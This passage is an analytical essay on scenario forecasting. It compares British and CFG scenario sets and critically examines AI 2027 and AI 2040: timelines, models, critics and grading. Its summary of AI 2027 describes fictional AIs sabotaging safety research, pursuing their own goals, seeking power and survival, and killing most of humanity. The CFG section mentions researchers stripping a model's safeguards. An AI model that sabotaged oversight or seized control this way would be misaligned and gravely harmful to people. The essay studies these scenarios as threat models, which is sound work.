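An author can publish several stories instead of testing one, as the British government did in *AI Scenarios 2030*. For the original edition, GO-Science gave each of five uncertainties two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. It removed those that seemed implausible or incoherent, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition also has five narratives, but it has six uncertainties because GO-Science separated the loss of jobs from the spread of AI.

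The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. These questions have 512 possible sets of answers. The Centre discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest by similarity. It ended up with five scenarios, each with two endings.

A good set of scenarios includes differences that a single one would leave out. In two of the British scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI reaches the same level of ability, matching most people at most mental work. But people stay involved in most tasks in one, while AI pushes them out in the other. A reader who saw only one might think that AI's ability determines whether anyone checks its work.

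The paired endings have a different use, which is to show where a story could turn. In CFG's Plateau scenario, the two versions are identical until mid-2027, when a company finishes an enormous attempt to train a better AI. If the attempt disappoints, investors leave but people keep using cheap and helpful software. The ending is worse if the attempt succeeds, because a rival soon releases a similar model that anyone can download, a group of researchers breaks its safeguards, and hackers use the unprotected versions for a wave of attacks.

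Using several scenarios sacrifices depth. CFG says it deliberately left out most everyday disruption and changes in particular industries. In Plateau, accountants get AI agents, and the story then moves on to game developers without showing whether an auditor would object. GO-Science sensibly suggests combining the two approaches by asking what each of its worlds would mean for one's own area. The accounts author could place her firm in two or three of those worlds, changing the price of software and the attitude of regulators each time.

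Neither set contains probabilities. GO-Science put them outside the scope of its report. CFG considered adding them but wanted readers to think about each possibility instead of asking which was most likely. Readers can't work them out by counting either, for example by giving each of five scenarios a 20% chance. GO-Science expects the real future to mix elements of all five, so they aren't separate outcomes whose probabilities add up to 100%. CFG left out the possibility that powerful AI models are free to download but cause no large-scale harm, "not because it is unlikely" but because harmful futures mattered more for policy.

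The midpoint of a set of scenarios isn't a forecast either. CFG estimated how AI would score each year on RE-Bench, which compares AI systems with human experts on research tasks. For the end of 2025, the median prediction on the forecasting site Metaculus was 1.21, the same as CFG's figure for its Take-off scenario and close to its figures for the other scenarios with fast progress. CFG assumed smaller yearly gains in its gradual scenarios, so a reader who took the midpoint between fast and gradual as a safe guess would have guessed lower than the forecasters did. The experiments on multiple scenarios also found that reading several doesn't reliably improve people's own forecasts.

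### What to do with the results

An author should decide what each result would make her do before she runs the tests, since afterwards she will be tempted to explain the bad ones away. There are four things she can do:

- **Build on the case** if the conclusion survives every change that the evidence allows, holds at both ends of the target population, and has some evidence behind each load-bearing step. If she claims only that something is possible, it is enough that nobody can find a contradiction.
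- **Narrow the claim** if she can name the condition that separates the successes from the failures. The condition then belongs in the claim itself, where people who quote it will find it hard to leave out.
- **Add cases** if the results differ and she can't tell why. Each new case should differ from an old one in the feature she suspects. She can stop when new cases no longer change what she would write.
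- **Drop the argument** if a rival story has equally good evidence and she needs to say "probably", or if the narrowed claim is too small for her purpose.

The accounts author should drop the claim that most accounts departments will stop human checking within three years. She can keep the narrower claim that a firm could stop reviewing routine entries if all its records were in one system and its auditor would accept unreviewed entries or test a sample himself. In her survey, 35% of firms had all their records in one system. Of the 12 audit partners she interviewed, 3 would accept unreviewed accounts and another 2 suggested testing a sample. If the two conditions are unrelated, about 15% of firms meet both, though 12 interviews are too few to make that figure reliable.

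Whether that is enough depends on how she wanted to use the argument. A software supplier looking for its first hundred customers could use it once somebody has talked to the managers, but a civil servant planning for the loss of bookkeeping jobs couldn't, and would learn more from a proper survey of auditors than from another story about a firm.

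## Two published scenarios examined: AI 2027 and AI 2040

The AI Futures Project faced the same choices as in the accounts example, but its scenarios covered the whole world. It published *AI 2027* in April 2025 and *AI 2040* in July 2026. By November 2026, readers could check much of *AI 2027* against events, and critics had found weak points in both scenarios.

### What happens in AI 2027

Kokotajlo and colleagues follow a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind it. Lifland outlined the plot for AXRP in August 2026:

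1. AI agents improve during 2025 and 2026, above all at programming. By early 2026, AI software progresses 1.5 times as fast as it would if only people worked on it.
2. In early 2027 the agents come close to doing all of OpenBrain's programming, and China steals its leading model.
3. The AIs take over the research too and improve themselves. About a year after automating programming, they are far better than the best people at every mental task.
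4. Staff see signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research. Somebody resigns and leaks the evidence to *The New York Times*.
5. A committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down.

The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee carries on, and the AIs build successors that share the AIs' goals instead of the developers'. Robots build more robots, people defer to the AIs on everything, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain pauses for a few months and switches to a safer way of building AI, which works.

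AI 2027 draws on trends in computing, Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the companies and governments. The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. Kokotajlo had argued for working forwards in 2021, because most writers choose an ending and arrange the events to reach it, and real events don't unfold that way.

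The hopeful ending is an exception, because the team set out to write one. They tried for a while to find a version in which humanity had plenty of time to make the AI safe. Lifland says they couldn't make the politics realistic, so in the published version people succeed with only a few months to spare and without being sure the AI is safe. The failure to find a realistic version with more time is informative in the same way as the verification gap the group found in its pause plan.

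The tabletop exercises also show how far the team trusted its own scenario. They begin in April 2027 of the story, which the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page calls the last point "anywhere close to a robust prediction". The events that made the scenario famous all happen later. After April 2027, governments start to consider extreme moves, and the games diverge. In some, the AI does what people want. In others Taiwan is invaded, and a few end in a world war.

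### The choice of year

Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2027 when the team started the first draft in January 2024. In February 2025, two months before publication, he moved it to 2028. Lifland's median was 2031 by the time the scenario appeared. The team kept 2027 anyway because, according to Astral Codex Ten at the launch, it was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year and "it would be annoying to change".

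Lifland later added in a forum discussion that moving a nearly finished story to 2028 would have taken a lot of work, and that the story was supposed to represent Kokotajlo's view, since giving one person the final say seemed better than design by committee. He thinks the most likely year is a fair choice if it falls between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors are open about it. The reader he was answering thought a later year would have been wiser, because once 2027 has passed uneventfully, people will say that the forecasters are always wrong and ignore the warning. Lifland had given some weight to the opposite worry, that people needed to hear how soon things could get strange.

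The team said how 2027 compared with its other estimates, but in places many readers never saw. The "80th percentile" description was in a blog post. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the scenario's introduction only on 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

In January 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* listed errors in articles from *The Guardian*, *The Independent*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror*, which had reported that Kokotajlo was delaying his forecast of doom. The journalists had confused the modal (most likely) year, the median date, and the date a computer model gives when every input is set to its median value.

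Several articles compared the old modal year with the new model's date, which made the change look larger than it was. They also presented the model's default date as Kokotajlo's view, though it came from Lifland's inputs. The group accepted part of the blame because it hadn't prominently reported its old medians or its new modal year.

The newspapers were right that the forecast had slipped. Under the group's convention of counting each year as its midpoint, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved later by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, and Lifland's by three and a half. But the articles wrongly implied that anyone had been confident about 2027. A title with a year in it makes that mistake easy, much as the label "business as usual" did for the climate pathway.

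### Marcus on the missing probabilities

In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who saw part of *AI 2027* in draft, welcomes its attempt to shake people out of passivity but calls it a work of fiction. He mainly objects that Kokotajlo and colleagues describe one future and give no probabilities for the alternatives. He thinks the plot needs a series of longshots, such as reliable agents and new forms of AI memory, to all arrive on time. If there are eight, he writes, and each independently has a 5% chance, the chance of all eight is 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion.

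He offers 5% as a generous figure, but the result depends almost entirely on it. If each step has a 70% chance, the product is about 6%. The steps also aren't independent, because an AI good enough to automate programming makes the later research breakthroughs more likely. The product is also the probability of this one scenario only.

Marcus also finds no mechanism behind the successive AIs, called Agent-1 to Agent-5. For example, OpenBrain trains Agent-2 on data that other AIs generate. He accepts that this works for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but objects that nobody knows how to check invented data about a war between India and Pakistan. This is a good objection to an AI that suddenly excels at everything, but a weaker one to the first half of the plot, which needs AIs to excel at programming and AI research before anything else.

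One of his own forecasts has fared badly. He expected systems like Agent-1 to remain demonstrations, "still being debugged", for years, but by September 2025 Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, was bringing in more than $500 million a year.

He is right that *AI 2027* lacks probabilities where they matter most. Its supplements give a probability distribution for when a superhuman coder will arrive, but nothing comparable for the sequence that ends in extinction. Lifland says the team considered the race ending more likely than the slowdown. The team wrote the second ending partly to answer this kind of criticism, because they feared that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were. They also offered $2,500 for any high-quality rival scenario.

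### The timeline model

In 2025, a computational physicist reviewed the code behind the date and found a stranger problem. One of the two methods in the timelines supplement uses the "time horizon" measured by METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems. An AI has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take a person an hour. The model starts from a horizon of 15 minutes in 2025 and estimates when the horizon will be long enough for a superhuman coder.

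The forecasters gave about 40% probability to steady exponential growth and about 40% to growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time needed for *n* doublings on the faster curve is:

T(n) = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and T(n) approaches 45 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon before the end of 2029, whatever the starting point. A reader who replaced the 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds found that the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved later, to 2035.

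The same formula shows why the disagreement between two of the forecasters hardly affected the date on this curve. One thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months of work, and Lifland thought ten years. At 2,000 working hours a year, these horizons are about 10 and 16 doublings from 15 minutes. The doublings take 29 and 37 months on the faster curve, so requiring a horizon 80 times longer adds only eight months. They take 45 and 73 months at a steady 4.5 months per doubling. These figures leave out the model's separate allowance for AI speeding up research, which makes all the dates earlier.

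The critic thought the arguments for the faster curve were thin and noticed that the 10% had no uncertainty attached, even though it was one of the most influential numbers in the model. Lifland checked the critique for errors, agreed with some of it and disagreed on broader questions of method. He removed one argument from the supplement and released an updated model. His median moved from 2031 to 2033 that July, partly because of corrections to the model. A year later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) themselves wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon a fully automated programmer would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

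This damages the story less than one might expect, because the year in it didn't come from the model. Lifland told AXRP that the team worked on the timelines forecast late in the project, when changing the plot would have taken a lot of work, so the forecast mainly explained their reasoning. But readers who saw the graphs could easily have thought the date was based on them. It is as if the author in the accounts example had chosen three years by judgement and then published a spreadsheet that gave three years.

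### A smooth path and an undefended world

Max Harms agrees with Kokotajlo and colleagues about most things, including the danger. In MIRI's response, he objects that the story is "unrealistically smooth". He would expect events such as tariffs on AI chips, a war or the arrest of an important chief executive to cause delays over thirty months. In April 2025 he predicted that people would look back and call the scenario too fast, and there were headlines to roughly that effect the following January. Lifland has conceded much of this.

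Harms also doubts that one company would be months ahead, because researchers change jobs and talk at parties. In the scenario, OpenBrain can risk slowing down only because it has such a lead. Harms regards the slowdown ending as "an exercise in hope" and thinks AI 2027 should have labelled it as one.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, sets aside the dates and disputes the race ending. He objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. In the same scenario, medicine cures cancer by 2029 and microscopic robots are on the way, so the world should also be able to filter its air. He estimates that better ventilation could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warning of infection by 3, and even simple ways of strengthening the immune system by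 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, enough to stop measles from spreading. The AI might still kill a great many people, but even a fair chance of partial failure could deter it from attacking.

Lifland answers that the biological weapon hardly matters. He thinks the outcome is "overdetermined" once everybody defers to AIs with the wrong goals and those AIs run the economy and the government. That seems right as far as it goes, and Buterin accepts that his defences work only if the leading AI doesn't already control local security, can't hack every defence at once and hasn't persuaded people that defending themselves is unnecessary.

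So the story depends on no one else having a capable AI of their own. Buterin thinks governments and companies can influence whether anyone else does, by spreading the technology and building defences. He worries that people who assume there will be a single winner, as in the story, will try to make sure it is their side. Kokotajlo and colleagues could have tested how much the story depends on this premise by keeping the plot but including several AIs of nearly equal ability that answer to different people.

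### How the 2021 essay turned out

The team cites one more reason to take *AI 2027* seriously, which is Kokotajlo's earlier success with *What 2026 looks like*. He wrote it more than a year before ChatGPT, and it describes AIs that reason in notes to themselves, restrictions on chip exports to China and training runs costing over $100 million. A detailed grading, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), picked out 35 predictions for the first three years:

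| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

The grader spent about an hour on this, relied mostly on intuition, and chose which sentences to count. One of them, "the hype is building", was vague, but others were specific, and several of the successful predictions did not follow from an obvious trend.

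Clara Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the essay with its author. He had expected AI propaganda to divide the internet into separate systems for liberals and conservatives, and thinks he was basically wrong. He expected new chip factories to end the shortage in 2024, but they were late. He thought companies would train agents on games such as Diplomacy, but they used programming, mathematics and web research. He also underestimated chatbot use, predicting that hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots in 2026, and he says the number is already in the billions. He attributes getting the exact years right partly to luck.

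This is an impressive record for one essay, but it is weak evidence that writing stories is a good way to forecast. People noticed the essay because it came true. If twenty people had written future histories in 2021, and each had a 10% chance of looking this good by luck, there would have been an 88% chance that at least one did. The 35 predictions also aren't independent, because anyone who guessed in 2021 that companies would keep enlarging language models, and that people would pay for them, would have got many of the predictions right.

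*What 2026 looks like* answers critics of this kind by challenging anyone who criticises it with hindsight to produce an equally detailed and more accurate story that they wrote in 2021. That is a fair challenge to someone who claims the essay was easy to write, but it doesn't show whether the essay's accuracy came from writing stories or from Kokotajlo's knowledge, in which case he might have done as well with a list of probabilities. His one piece of evidence that the stories helped is that he only thought to ask how chatbots would come to describe themselves because he had reached that point in the plot.

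The essay stops in 2026, before any superhuman AI appears, so its success is some evidence that Kokotajlo can judge the speed of ordinary progress, but almost no evidence that he can predict what happens when AIs take over the research.

### Grading AI 2027

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the first year of the AI 2027 scenario with actual events (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). For each numerical prediction, they calculated how fast the real world was moving relative to the scenario, so that 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. The aggregate was about 0.65, or 65%. They judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule. By July, with more data, they thought the aggregate was "more like 75%", and in August it was judged to be between 70% and 90%.

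An average of this kind depends on which things go into it and how. When Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged individual predictions instead of categories, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. The parts varied much more than that:

| Measure | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 (starting from 72%) | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annual revenue of the leading company in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
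| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The programming time horizon was on schedule (1.04) compared with a central run of the 2025 model, but well behind (0.66) compared with a graph that readers saw in 2025, which the team had published by mistake.

How much AI speeds up AI research matters far more to the plot than the other measures. Without that speed-up there is no intelligence explosion in 2027, however much money OpenBrain makes. The speed-up was behind schedule in February, mainly because the team had decided that it had overestimated the effect at the beginning of 2025. A critic calculated from the team's figures that the speed-up was only 17% of what the story had by then. A reader who saw only the 65% figure would have missed this.

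### Why the forecasts moved

The team's own dates changed several times over the same period, and the reasons matter as much as the dates. Here are the two main forecasters' medians for AGI, from the group's January 2026 history:

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July or August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

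Lifland attributes his November move to early results from a new model, which the group published in December. So a good part of his four-year change came from repairing and replacing the model, and a smaller part from news about AI. Kokotajlo's more direct reason in November was that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the story.

Then the dates came forward again. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. They gave four reasons:

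- METR had published a new version of its time-horizon tests.
- There were results from three new models.
- Both forecasters now thought the time horizon was doubling faster. Kokotajlo's estimate went from every 5.5 months to every 4.
- Kokotajlo was so impressed by one of the new models that he lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of work to one.

The first two are new data, the third is partly a re-examination of old data, and the last is a change of assumption. Cutting the requirement to a third removes about 1.6 doublings. At four months each, that accounts for roughly six months of a shift of about a year and a half. Kokotajlo had a reason for the change, but nobody had measured an automated coder in the meantime, so a reader who treats the whole shift as a measurement gives those six months too much weight.

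### The news of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks inside the company. They estimated that AI capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as in the past, but said they wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

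Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. *AI 2027* reaches that level five months later, so the measure that had looked worst in February was now ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the fastest version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

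All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. A company would then do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human team and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AIs able to do all office work will exist before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, put the chance of a superhuman researcher before 2029 at 50%.

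They reached 2027 in several ways. For example, extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives the second half of 2027, while extending the speed-up reported by Anthropic's staff gives mid-2028. But these methods share much of their evidence, and the METR report had the most influence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important data, saying it could help competitors. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to say exactly how much. If the true figure is near the bottom of METR's range, the five-month lead shrinks or disappears.

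Other observers disagree about how far forecasts should move. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks the update goes in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He asks why anyone needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying about their own pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he points to an estimate published six weeks before the report, which put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

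Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws on different data, which OpenAI and Google have published about how their staff use AI. These data show AI completing far shorter tasks than METR's tests would suggest. At an 80% success rate, the length of tasks AI completed at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Naam's explanation is that tests favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He uses little data from Anthropic, which hasn't released the same kind, so he and METR are partly describing different companies.

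Both could be right, since an AI might fail at most long, messy assignments and still speed up research by doing thousands of short ones. But Naam's figures are a good reason not to treat the scenario as vindicated when its authors have only returned to their original year and the event they forecast hasn't happened.

Even if AI 2027 proves accurate up to the committee's vote, that won't favour either ending, because the race and slowdown stories share the same events until then. Nor will it show that the AIs would have the goals described. In the race ending, they come to value power and survival for their own sake, and Lifland remembers the team giving that outcome a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. Kokotajlo's record is a reason to trust him more about 2027, but extending that trust to 2030 requires an argument about what AIs will want and who will be able to stop them, which benchmark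 scores can't provide.

### AI 2040 as a recommendation

*AI 2040* begins in a world much like that of *AI 2027* and asks how it could turn out well. Without action by the American and Chinese governments, superintelligence would arrive in 2030, according to the AI Futures Project. The group calls its answer Plan A. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to both scenarios, summarises it:

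1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of AI chips, find the existing ones and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. The group estimates that they could find 98.5% of them.
2. Companies go on building better AIs under a shared limit, which rises at the same time in both countries.
3. In the mid-2030s they stop at AIs about as able as the greatest human experts. They keep these AIs in guarded data centres and use them to work out how to make more powerful ones safe.
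4. Around 2040, once everyone is sure that the AIs are safe, governments hand them final authority over matters such as nuclear weapons. People continue to make ordinary policy.

The plan limits the delay because agreements break down, computing gets cheaper, and someone could be secretly using the missing 1.5% of chips. The group calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to become decisive.

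The American government in the story makes only good decisions, by "narrative fiat", while everyone else follows their own interests, which includes trying to cheat. This is a sensible way to test whether the deal would hold, because China is the party whose behavior has to be believable, but it doesn't test whether America would propose the deal. One reader of the launch post complained that the story leaves out the possibility that a president who had concluded that AI companies were too powerful might simply take them over.

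The group paid a consultant to find fault with its drafts, then asked him to publish his remaining objections alongside the launch. It didn't review his essay first. His main complaint is that *AI 2040* is an "optimistic forecast" rather than a forecast or a set of recommendations. He says it leaves out anything undesirable and anything implausible, so readers can't tell whether the group wants an event it includes, is indifferent to it or added it for realism.

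His best example is the handover. In 2038 AI safety becomes a proper science, in 2039 people begin to trust AIs, and in 2040 people hand control to the AIs. He would want this to happen far more slowly, since ordinary people could hardly understand and consent to it in that time. He can't tell whether the group disagrees or merely thinks nothing slower is feasible. The same goes for "five centuries in five years", the story's description of progress after the agreement, which he doubts anybody wants. He advised the group to remove every date after the agreement, but the 2040 date appears in the title.

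*Introducing Plan A* inadvertently supports him on this. It explains that the AIs begin an intelligence explosion soon after the handover "just for narrative flow", and that if the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that long. A reader of the scenario sees superintelligence in 2040 and has no reason to guess that a delay of sixty years would be acceptable. As another commenter replied, the supplements cover much of this, including the choice of 2040, but they help only readers who open them.

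The critic also objects that the group takes a race between America and China for granted. He expects AI to cause serious political trouble inside both countries well before superintelligence, and this trouble would make both governments cautious. During the Cold War, he notes, domestic conflicts kept the United States from competing with the Soviet Union as hard as it could have. If influential people keep describing a race as natural, not racing sounds naive, and the description may help cause one. Marcus made the same charge against *AI 2027*, which he thought would feed the fears of hawks in both countries.

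One reasonable defence of the group's approach is that an agreement that works between enemies should also work between governments that trust each other, while the reverse isn't true. This justifies designing the inspections for the worst case, but not telling readers that the worst case is the normal one, and readers can't see the alternative in a single story. Neither critic has evidence that a scenario has made any official keener to race, so the size of that risk is unknown.

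His last objection is that the group too readily accepts the idea of a sudden jump in AI abilities. He argues that AI has done far better in tests than most people expected but has had modest effects on the world, and that a forecaster should explain why the next decade will be different. Kokotajlo replied that he was sympathetic to the other criticisms but "very unsympathetic" to this one. He said that he has made more public predictions about AI and its effects than almost anyone, and that they have been fairly accurate overall. AI companies' revenue has grown faster than in *AI 2027*. He added that using AI to speed up AI research is itself a real-world effect, and probably the most important kind.

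The reply fairly disputes the word "uncritically", given how much modelling the group has published, and METR's later estimate supports the point about research. But the reply doesn't explain why the effects elsewhere have been so much smaller, and Plan A relies on large effects there. In the story, each citizen's yearly payment from the new wealth rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035.

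### Both works against the six-part justification

Neither AI 2027 nor AI 2040 sets out to provide the kind of justification recommended for the accounts example, but most of the material for one is scattered across the related supplements, posts and interviews.

| What a justification should state | AI 2027 | AI 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | Partly. It is "one of many possible futures", but its authors don't say how many of them share its lesson about racing | Partly. It covers worlds in which America's leaders want a deal, though not how common those are |
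| Features on which the result depends | Partly. Supplements cover computing, dates, AI goals and security, but the story has one dominant company and doesn't test the alternative | Mostly. The deal depends on finding the chips and checking their use |
| Where the case stands on each, with evidence | Good on computing, mixed on dates, thin on AI goals and politics | Good on chips, thin on American politics |
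| Direction of bias | Stated, but late or in a separate post: faster than its authors' medians | Stated for America's choices, unclear for much of what follows |
| Rejected cases | Partly. It has two endings, and Lifland later described the ones that failed | Partly. It discusses other plans, but gives little room to countries that trust each other |
| Conclusions not claimed | Clear. It isn't a recommendation, and 2027 isn't a certainty | Partly. It isn't a prediction that governments will act, but readers can't tell which later events it recommends |

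On this evidence, *AI 2027* gives good support to the claim that AI could begin to automate its own development within a few years, which many readers in 2025 thought absurd. It gives weaker support to any particular date, and its ending illustrates a danger without establishing how likely it is. *AI 2040* makes a serious case that two governments that distrust each other could check each other's AI projects. It gives much less reason to think that they will try, or that 2040 is the right year to hand over control.

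Both works would have scored better with a few more words. For *AI 2027*, a subtitle such as "a fast scenario; our median is later" might have prevented most of the January headlines. In *AI 2040*, the group could label each major event with a letter: W for something it wants, R for something it included for realism, and N for something that only advances the plot, such as the intelligence explosion of 2040.
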